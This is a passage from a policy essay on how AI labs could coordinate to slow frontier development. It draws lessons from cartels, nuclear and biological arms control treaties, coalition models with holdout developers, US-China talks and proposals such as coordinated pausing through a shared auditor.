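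If an AI safety agreement were illegal, a lab that regretted joining could report it in exchange for antitrust leniency, leaving its rivals to face the penalties. Members of a lawful agreement could adapt this idea by reducing the penalty for any lab that reported its own breach before an evaluator found it. This would help most with accidents like OpenAI's, where staff noticed part of the problem in late May but might have hesitated to tell competitors.

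Leniency would be less effective against deliberate cheating. It works on cartels because several companies hold evidence of the same offence and each fears that another will report it. A lab that breaks a safety agreement on its own has no partner to fear, though its employees and cloud suppliers may know about the breach.

### What AI labs could copy

Frontier labs are in some ways well placed to police each other as cartels do, but what they most need to control is much harder to count.

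| | Lysine and citric acid cartels | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five in each | Five main American developers |
| Contact | Monthly reports and regular meetings | Easy to arrange, if lawful |
| What members count | Tons of an identical product | Compute or days of waiting, but there is no agreed unit of capability |
| Early sign of cheating | Lost customers | Often none before a model's release |
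| What a cheat gains | Extra sales | Possibly a lead that keeps growing |
| How it makes amends | Buys from members that sold too little | Gives up compute or waits longer, but can't easily return a lead |

Labs could copy the frequent reports, the regular meetings to clear up suspicions and the hired monitor. They could also copy a rule from the sodium gluconate cartel, which cut a company's quota for the next year if it had sold too much. Suppose each lab may use 10^25 operations a month for training, and one uses 1.2 × 10^25. The others could reduce its allowance to 0.8 × 10^25 the next month. If they expected to catch only half of such breaches, they would have to cut the allowance by at least twice the excess, to 0.6 × 10^25 or less, so that no lab could expect to gain by cheating.

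Taking back compute would still leave the lab with any model it had trained in breach of the agreement. The lab could share that model with its rivals, much as Haarmann & Reimer passed business back to ADM, but then every lab would be further ahead than the agreement allowed. Deleting the model would be better, although the staff would still remember how they made it. A cartel's methods therefore suit a cap on compute much better than a promise to limit capability.

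Cartels also have a way of reducing the temptation to cheat that AI labs couldn't safely use. Levenstein and Suslow describe a model by the economists Rotemberg and Saloner in which members are most tempted to cheat during a boom, because there are more sales to take from each other. The cartel therefore lowers its agreed price until cheating is no longer profitable. AI labs would probably be most tempted to cheat when a breakthrough seemed close, and relaxing their limits then would weaken restraint when they most needed it.

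## Rivals with no antitrust law to fear: evidence from arms control

Governments negotiating arms treaties don't have to worry about competition law, and they can agree to any inspections they like. If they still fail to reach a deal because they can't settle how to check on each other, then verification is an obstacle in its own right, and AI labs could face it even with an antitrust waiver. Three Cold War treaties dealt with the problem differently. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests didn't cover tests that needed inspectors to verify, the 1972 ban on biological weapons did without inspectors, and the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles stationed inspectors at factory gates.

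### Seven inspections a year or three

In the 1950s nuclear tests spread fallout around the world, and public alarm pushed the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union towards a ban. Underground tests made a ban difficult because from a distance they can look like small earthquakes. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes a meeting in Geneva in the summer of 1958, where experts concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They didn't settle who would staff the posts, or who would decide when inspectors should visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

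Negotiations began that October and got stuck on the number of visits. The Americans wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory, enough to check a fifth of the tremors that instruments couldn't identify. The Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's chronology of the talks, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". It later went back to offering two or three. By February 1963 the Americans were asking for seven, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

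The American figures imply about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If ten of those were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, 20 visits would have a 90% chance of reaching at least one test, seven visits 53%, and three visits 27%. Inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors, so the real chances were probably better. The number of visits mattered, but a final gap of two to four a year seems a small reason for a treaty to fail.

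An official history, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, attributes the failure to ban all nuclear tests to differences over verification. Burr and Montford's documents suggest that both sides had other motives. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The American Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that inspections would work, but they also wanted to keep testing because they thought American superiority depended on it, and better inspections would not have changed that.

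On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The final talks opened on 15 July, and the American, British and Soviet governments signed 21 days later, according to an oral history of American diplomacy (ADST, 2016). Testing then moved underground and became routine, much as AI development would continue in private if labs limited only their public releases.

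The treaty also survived some possible breaches. Underground tests sometimes vented radioactive gas across borders, and the National Security Archive (2013) describes an informal understanding that spared both superpowers public criticism for it. The ban would have ended if either side had followed a grim trigger strategy, which means permanently ending cooperation after the other side's first breach.

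### A treaty without inspectors

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Britain, which had already done so, proposed a treaty that included on-site verification and a ban on research. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

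A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its reserve plants could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. A former deputy director of Biopreparat put the workforce at about 70,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

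Western governments got an insider's account only in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. In the earlier estimate for AI labs, a secret known to 1,000 employees lasted less than two months on average. The Soviet programme stayed secret much longer, partly because people who talked risked far more than a lawsuit. It also compartmentalised knowledge, which an AI lab could also do. Even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn about the highest-level decisions, according to the National Defense University.

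Discovery didn't end the programme either. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it. Gorbachev knew about it but denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, and Russia agreed to open its military laboratories. Its negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and Russia still had not opened three of the laboratories when Leitenberg testified in 2014. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) sees this as part of a general pattern in which Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the arms control process.

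The convention shows that rivals will sometimes sign a promise they can't check. But the United States had already given up these weapons on its own, so signing required little more of it. A lab could just as easily sign an unverifiable agreement that only committed it to what it already planned to do, but the convention doesn't show that a lab would sign one that required giving up a lead.

### Missiles at the factory gate

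The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but many of the missiles covered by the treaty sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States therefore proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

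The final treaty gave inspectors narrower rights. Each side listed its missiles, let the other check the list, and destroyed the missiles while the other's inspectors watched. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994). Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits to declared sites over 13 years. The limit was 20 a year at first and fewer later, whereas a generation earlier Khrushchev had refused to allow more than three a year.

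At one plant in each country, up to 30 inspectors lived outside the gates and checked what came out. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the permitted SS-25, which looked very similar from the outside, as the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* explains. Opening every container would have shown the Americans how the SS-25 was built, so the United States developed a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of the permitted one.

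Inspection rights under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denies. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019) gives the American account, in which Russia tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed both kinds of test, but by combining them Russia could develop a forbidden weapon. A lab might likewise combine permitted small experiments and safety research into an advance that its agreement ruled out. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

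### Why thorough inspections can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states can nearly always prove compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they want. But those inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

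In their model, one state may secretly build weapons. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and monitoring detects an attempt with probability τ (tau). The deal creates a total benefit S that the two sides can share, and a successful cheat ends up better off than a caught one by an amount written here as G. With δ as the discount factor, monitoring is good enough to deter cheating when:

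δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the largest reward for compliance that the cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain. With invented values of δ = 0.95, S = 5, G = 12 and k = 0.05, monitoring must have at least a 14% chance of detecting a secret effort that has a 10% chance of success each month. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 34%. A technology that lets a cheat succeed quickly therefore needs much more intrusive inspection.

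That is the lower limit on access. If every inspection thorough enough to reach 34% also taught the inspecting side enough to make breaking the deal worthwhile, no level of inspection would work. Without such leaks, some level of inspection always supports a deal in the model, however tempting it is to cheat. This result assumes that inspections cost nothing and that a state caught cheating loses the benefits of the deal. The second assumption failed badly in the biological weapons case.

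Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three periods of military competition that account for almost 40% of the world's arms spending over two centuries.

| Subject of the talks | Could rivals check from outside? | What inspectors might also have learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes, construction took years and was hard to hide | Nothing, as nobody needed inspectors | Treaties held until the mid-1930s |
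| Air and land forces in the same period | No, civilian factories and conscripts could quickly serve a war | How low British stocks had fallen | No agreement |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | How to overthrow Saddam Hussein | No lasting deal, then war |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | Secrets of other weapons | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Much less, under narrower rules | INF Treaty |

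Iraq is the most worrying precedent for AI labs. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces, where a visit would have shown how his guards protected him. He had reason to fear this, since the CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A lab that kept an evaluator away from its training code might be hiding a breach of the agreement or protecting a trade secret, and its rivals couldn't tell which.

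### What inspectors would learn at an AI lab

Coe and Vaynman argue that the conflict between verification and secrecy is worst when what inspectors need to see is in the same place as other secrets. At Votkinsk, inspectors needed to know a missile's type, and the secret was how it worked inside. The best evidence that a training run kept within its limits is its code, data and weights, which are themselves the secrets. Training methods are especially hard to protect because an inspector who has understood one can't unlearn it.

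Some commitments expose much less than others. A count of chips reveals a lab's capacity, much of which its suppliers already know. The job logs needed to check a waiting period reveal more, because they show what the lab is working on. Checking a limit on reinforcement learning might require access to the tasks and scoring methods that a lab most wants to keep from competitors. Labs that have fallen behind would also want to hide that, just as the British Admiralty opposed inspections in 1932 partly because they might expose its shortages.

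In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' confidential business information.

An outside monitor could ease the conflict by reporting only whether each side was complying, like the intermediary suggested earlier for AI labs. This works only if both sides believe that the monitor is impartial and that nobody has infiltrated it, which Iraq had good reason to doubt. Anthropic reduces the risk of a leak by withholding model architecture from METR, but this somewhat limits what METR can check.

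Confidential computation, in which secure hardware releases only a verdict, could be used to check model weights much as the sensor at Votkinsk was used to check missiles. Amodo calls this general approach "structured transparency". The parties agree on a narrow claim, such as that the model a lab uses for AI research is one that passed certain tests, and check it without revealing the weights or training data. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this raises the chance of detecting a violation without teaching the inspecting side much else.

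*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that such methods could reduce secrecy concerns to a level that nuclear negotiators coped with, if someone develops the methods beforehand. It also notes that the superpowers tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests the simpler precaution of building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors are less likely to come across unrelated secrets.

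*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence than for AI in general. It argues that work on superintelligence would be distinguishable from most civilian AI development, and that no economy would depend on the technology before it existed. This may be too optimistic about today's labs, which can use the same chips to serve customers and train stronger models.

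### Did inspections matter more than political will?

The test ban talks suggest that states will accept restraint before they have settled how to verify it. The nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, and the pause lasted nearly three years across two American presidencies, according to *Working with the Adversary* (2023) by CNA, an American defence research organisation. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the two sides carried out more than 200 tests by the end of 1962. The talks therefore give less reason to expect that restraint will last once one rival abandons it.

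Political will may also have to come first. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the question of whether adversaries want to negotiate comes before the question of how to enforce a deal. The timing of the treaties supports him. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 increased both sides' interest in a test ban, and the missile talks began to progress only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. His government decided that inspections would embarrass the Soviet military more than weaken it.

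Coe and Vaynman treat that change of mind as making inspections less dangerous. But leaders who want an agreement have a reason to judge its risks acceptable, so this explanation is hard to separate from the political one. They also argue that domestic opponents have a case only because secrecy rules out thorough inspections. That doesn't fit the Joint Chiefs of 1963 very well, because they valued testing for its own sake. A lab that wanted to keep racing could likewise complain about verification indefinitely.

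American labs share a government and courts, which the superpowers did not. In Coe and Vaynman's model, thorough inspections are dangerous because nothing stops the inspecting state from exploiting what it learns. If OpenAI used training methods it learned through an inspection of Anthropic, Anthropic could sue. The government could also require both companies by law to admit inspectors, whereas no one could have forced Khrushchev to. The threat of a lawsuit is incomplete protection because it is hard to prove where an engineer got an idea, but it should still allow American companies to accept closer inspection than hostile states would. It would not help with a Chinese developer outside the reach of American courts.

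## Developers that do not sign

If the five leading American labs agreed to limit development and could check one another perfectly, a sixth developer that hadn't signed could still train whatever it liked. While the members waited, it could win customers who wanted the newest model, hire researchers who would rather keep building, and use the extra months to catch up or pull ahead. Better inspections wouldn't help, because nobody would have broken the agreement. Such a developer, called a holdout, would also share in whatever safety the others' restraint brought, without limiting its own development.

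### When a coalition holds together

Cartels have the same problem, because a firm outside the cartel can charge the high price without limiting its own sales. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership* (1983), the economist Claude d'Aspremont and three colleagues gave two conditions for a cartel to last alongside such firms. A cartel is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett applied the same conditions to pollution treaties, which no court can force a country to join.

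In an invented case with six identical labs, a lab that restrains itself loses 10 in sales and time. Its restraint also gives every lab, including itself, a benefit of 4 by making a disaster that would hurt them all less likely. If k labs restrain themselves, each member gets 4k − 10 and each outsider gets 4k, so everyone gets 0 if no lab does.

A lab acting alone would get −6, and two members would get −2 each, so neither arrangement is worthwhile. Three members would get 2 each. If one of the three left, the other two would get −2 each if they continued, so they would give up too, leaving all three with 0. No member therefore wants to leave, which makes the coalition internally stable. It is also externally stable, because an outsider gets 12 but would get only 6 as a fourth member.

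A coalition of four would lose a member, because a lab that left would get 12 instead of 6 while the other three kept holding back. The stable result is therefore three members with 2 each and three outsiders with 12 each, although each of the six labs would get 14 if they all held back.

Suppose outsiders also take business from members, so that each member loses 1 for every outsider. A member then gets 4k − 10 − (6 − k) = 5k − 16.

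| Members | Each outsider gets | Each member gets | Each member gets if every outsider costs it 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −6 | −11 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | −6 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | −1 |
| 4 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | None left | 14 | 14 |

Three members would now get −1 each, so the smallest worthwhile coalition has four members, who get 4 each. This coalition is also stable. If one member left, the other three would abandon the agreement and the one that left would get 0. An outsider that joined would get 9 instead of the 16 it gets by staying out.

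The more harm each outsider does, the more members the coalition needs. If each outsider did more than 3 units of harm to every member, four members would no longer be enough. At more than 10 units, one holdout could make the agreement worthless to the other five. In Barrett's model, treaties attract many members only when cooperation gains them little.

### Which outsiders are close enough to matter

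The labs in the example are identical, but in reality an outsider does more harm the closer it is to the leaders. If Amodei is right that the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, any of them is close enough to matter. Alberto thinks the other labs will find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, an agreement between those two would cover the frontier for a while. Relying on this is risky, because Google has its own chips and might catch up.

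Estimates for Chinese developers vary more. Bloomberg Intelligence found the smallest gap by comparing scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. The best Chinese model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Inc. Russia contrasts this with an April evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which put another DeepSeek model about eight months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects several later estimates, including one by Epoch AI.

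| Who estimated it | When | Gap | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October | 3% of the score | Best Chinese and American models on LiveBench |
| Mozilla | September | 3 to 6 months | Open-weight models and the frontier |
| AI Futures Project | August | 4 to 8 months | Chinese and American capabilities in general |
| Epoch AI | Reported in November | 6 to 7 months | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 |
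| NIST | April | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier |
| Tom's Hardware | November | Up to 9 months | A forecast that assumes less access to American chips and models |

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported the 3% gap between Chinese and US models as the smallest on record. That figure doesn't convert into months, and it depends heavily on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, the leading Chinese model scored 47 in November and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%. Part of that difference comes from newer American models and a change in the index's method. Even on LiveBench, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

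Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the estimates for the two groups overlap. Open-weight holdouts cause an extra problem because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If open-weight developers remain six months behind the leaders, an agreement can delay a dangerous ability among the leaders, but the public will eventually get it from another developer.

Whether a gap of this size matters depends on how long the agreement lasts. By any of the estimates in months, Anthropic could delay pretraining for six weeks without a Chinese developer catching up, but a two-year halt could give one enough time to do so.

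### How far followers depend on leaders

*“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that people should ask what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. It divides Chinese capabilities into a home-grown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. Sources of the second part include smuggled chips, espionage, researchers returning from abroad, reinforcement-learning tasks bought from American suppliers, and help from American models.

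It also includes distillation, in which a developer questions a stronger model many times and trains its own model on the answers. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on distillation. tilmanr and Schaeffer pay distillation particular attention because it is plausibly important and American labs can do something about it.

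A simple calculation shows why this dependence matters. Suppose a follower is G months behind and keeping pace. A share h of its progress is home-grown, and the rest speeds up or slows down with the leaders. If the leaders slow to a share p of their normal speed, the follower moves at h + (1 − h)p, so it catches up after:

G / (h(1 − p)) months

A follower six months behind, whose progress came entirely from its own work, would take six months to catch leaders that had stopped. It would take 12 months if only half its progress came from its own work, and 24 months if the leaders also slowed to half speed instead of stopping.

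The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Given its estimate that the American lead is four to eight months, this implies that one-third to two-thirds of Chinese progress would continue without American help. The formula probably underestimates followers' speed slightly, because a follower can keep distilling a leader's existing model after the leader has stopped improving it. Limiting release would curb distillation faster, since outsiders can't query a model they can't access.

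The group also thinks pacing could leave the United States further ahead in the long run. American labs can't yet keep out hackers working for a foreign state, so if they race to build superhuman AI, China might obtain it soon afterwards. If they slow down and improve their security, they might keep a larger lead when it matters most. The argument is plausible but depends on how the labs use the time.

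### What China has said

In his September essay, Amodei called for both cooperation with China and measures to hold it back. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

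China Daily made a more specific objection, comparing the plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (quoted by Tom's Hardware in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). Any late joiner could make the same complaint. Amodei wants a large lead so that American labs have time to slow down, but China has little reason to help preserve that lead.

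The US and Chinese governments have agreed to hold talks on AI, but not on slowing its development. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government called the same arrangement the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

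President Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appeared in no written statement. Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

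Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before even the incident channel could work, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow, partly because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

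IFP wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid capability gains and to prepare verification measures, both of which later negotiators could build on.

### Waiting for enough signatures

An agreement can specify that it takes effect only when enough developers have joined. In the first version of the example, a lab that leaves a coalition of six gets 20 instead of 14. If the agreement required all six to join, a lab that refused to sign would get 0, so it would do better to sign and get 14.

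A requirement that all six labs sign discourages refusal only if the others would really abandon the agreement when one refuses. If five signed, they could still get 10 each by going ahead without the sixth, which might expect them to do so, refuse, and collect 20. A minimum of three is more believable because two labs would lose money by continuing alone. Strict requirements can also prevent an agreement from ever starting. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still have not.

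A rule that named the five American labs would remove the nearest holdouts. Adding the leading Chinese developers would make the agreement safer for its signatories, but the American or Chinese government could then block it by telling its companies not to sign. The AI Futures Project would start with American companies alone and let them speed up again if China were about to take the lead. It thinks this could gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

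The difficulty with starting at home is deciding how large a lead is enough. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be, and reported in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is winning, even though Chinese models consistently trail in evaluations. If so, "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

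Labs could partly answer her by agreeing on a threshold in advance. For example, they could stay within their limits as long as the best outside model was at least four months behind. They would also have to choose who measures the gap. On Mozilla's estimate of three to six months, the limits might already have lapsed, while on NIST's estimate the gap would exceed the threshold by months.

### Making it costly to stay out

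The other way to recruit holdouts is to reduce what they gain from staying outside. In the first version of the example, an outsider gives up 6 by joining any coalition that is already working. A penalty of more than 6 on every outsider would therefore bring in all six labs, and each would get 14. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, penalized countries that hadn't joined by restricting trade with them in the banned chemicals.

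Chips are the obvious thing to restrict in AI. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

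Such pressure appears to slow Chinese developers. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. But Tom's Hardware also reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips, which would make DeepSeek harder to pressure later.

The current chip controls also differ from the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which a country could escape by joining the protocol. Washington hasn't offered to exempt Chinese labs that agree to limit their training, so although the controls may slow a holdout down, they give it no reason to sign.

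American holdouts are more exposed to pressure because many labs rent computing capacity, some of it from rivals. But if Google and SpaceX agreed to stop renting chips to a lab that wouldn't sign, they could face an antitrust case over a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. The agreement's members would therefore need legal protection for this penalty as well as for the pause.

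Customers could help by buying only from developers that have signed. Governments and large companies might do this for sensitive work, which would put pressure on a lab that depends on business contracts. It would have much less effect on a developer that gives its model weights away. Some customers would also prefer a holdout because it had the newest model.

### A law for everyone, and whom it might protect

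A national law could bind every developer in the country, including Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has implied that he sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Amodei's proposed waiting period would work this way. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already, with very little preparation, require companies to pace their work, although some versions of this requirement might need approval from Congress. American law wouldn't stop a Chinese lab from training models, but it could restrict their sale in the United States.

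The main objection is that these tools could protect the leading companies. The subscribers who sued four labs in September agree that safety requires slower development, but they don't trust "private self-serving agreements" between the companies to achieve it. Chen (*White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, 2026) notes that a company with thousands of engineers can build a department to handle tests and audits, while a lab with 40 people can't. He found nothing in the White House accord or current bills that adjusts these duties to a company's size. A group of 26 state attorneys general has urged Congress to legislate on safety without shielding the leading companies from competition.

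How much a rule protects incumbents depends on what it limits. A cap on capability holds back the leaders first and lets smaller rivals catch up until they reach the cap too. Compute quotas based on current use would keep smaller rivals behind, much as the citric acid cartel's quotas preserved each member's share of the market. Lawmakers could exempt developers below a certain amount of training compute from audits, but as training became more efficient and the threshold fell, audits would cover some of the small labs the exemption was meant to spare.

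Penalties for holdouts are the most open to abuse. A start-up that rents its chips could lose access to them because larger rivals wrote conditions it couldn't meet. To prevent this, the agreement would have to admit any developer that kept the same commitments, and someone other than the existing members would have to decide who qualified.

Governments can misuse these powers too. The AI Futures Project prefers limits based on a company's estimated risk in the long run, but warns that an official could use such estimates to punish a company the government disliked. A fixed rule on how companies divide their compute is cruder, but it applies to all companies equally and makes favouritism easier to spot.

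## Agreements designed for weak verification

Labs can't yet check a rival's training runs with any confidence, so an agreement signed now would have to rely on partial evidence. The table shows four ways to design such an agreement.

| Design | What triggers the duty | Evidence | Response to a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit visible acts only | A model reaches an agreed test score | Launches and tests of public models | The others release their own models | Labs keep developing in private |
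| Take small reciprocal steps | Another lab's latest step | Public statements, evaluators' reports | The others undo their last step | The last steps are as tempting to break as a full pause |
| Share an auditor | A model fails a safety test | The auditor's tests | The auditor tells the others, and agreed penalties follow | The auditor's clients all lose when a model fails |
| Put the duty in law | A limit set by the government | Audits, company records, whistleblowers | Fines or orders to stop | Officials need powers and skills they may not have |

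### Limiting what everyone can see

In the simplest design, labs promise not to release any model that scores above a certain level on a test, such as one of hacking ability, until it has passed agreed safety checks. Rivals could respond quickly to a breach by releasing models they had already finished. The labs would have to specify in the contract whether a private trial with a few customers counts as a release.

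The hold would also lengthen the time when only the developer has the model. The AI Futures Project prefers that the public get a model before its developer uses it for AI research, because this order gives society longer to respond. A limit that applies only to release makes that order less likely.

### Small steps that others can match

Each lab could instead give up a little, wait for the others to do the same, and then give up a little more. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a lab that holds back while its rival races gets 2 a month instead of 6. If the agreement restricted only a tenth of the labs' work, and the payoffs shrank in proportion, that lab would lose 0.4 a month instead of 4.

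Small steps also reduce the share of breaches the labs need to catch at first. Suppose the labs restrict another tenth of their work each month, and δ is 0.8. A lab that cheats in the first month gains only 0.5 and puts all later cooperation at risk, so the labs need to catch about 6% of breaches. By the tenth month, at full restraint, they need to catch 31%, the same as if they had started there. They would have had nine months to improve their inspections, but a lab that planned to cheat could wait for the last step.

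Anthropic's 14-day wait looks like an opening move of this kind. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments and does not commit to them permanently. The six-week delay to pretraining is a bigger step and would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a passage quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

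OpenAI has also acted, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But each company acted alone, and nobody has worked out how many weeks of OpenAI's pause equal six weeks of Anthropic's delay. Without a way to compare such steps, a lab can't tell whether a rival has matched its own.

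### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett's scheme, from their 2023 paper "Coordinated Pausing", ties each pause to a test result. Felstead, who considers it the most developed pause proposal, describes five steps:

1. Frontier models undergo tests for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops further work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models.
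4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and look for ways to reduce the danger.
5. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds defined in advance.

In the voluntary version, each lab decides for itself whether to pause, which makes the scheme easy to join, but only public pressure stops a lab from carrying on. In the contractual version, labs promise each other to pause and face penalties if they don't, though a lab that runs its own tests can still hide a failure. In the auditor-run version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The three versions also carry different legal risks.

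The auditor solves the problem of hidden failures but creates awkward incentives for the labs. Rivals normally want an inspector to be strict with everyone else. Here, one lab's failure stops them all, so no lab wants to see a failure, except perhaps one so far behind that its own models wouldn't count as similar. The labs might therefore all press for easy tests. They would also argue about which models count as similar. Two models might have the same hacking score but very different training, and a lab whose model hadn't failed a test would have good reason to stress the difference.

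OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could do some of this work. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) reports that they modelled it on FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers, and plan to launch it around the end of the year. Meta and Nvidia oppose it, arguing that it would shield the three largest labs from smaller competitors. According to 龙's *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, it would support embedded evaluators and set rules for reporting incidents, but its founders disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. For coordinated pausing, this is a dispute about who can trigger a pause. American law also requires most brokers to join FINRA, an advantage the new body lacks.

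### The AI Futures Project's legal options

A law can compel labs to join an agreement and to give the access needed for verification. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published four options for pacing American developers and suggested trying them roughly in order of difficulty.

The first is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use their compute only to serve outside customers and leave any remaining chips idle. They could still save up data for later training and find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

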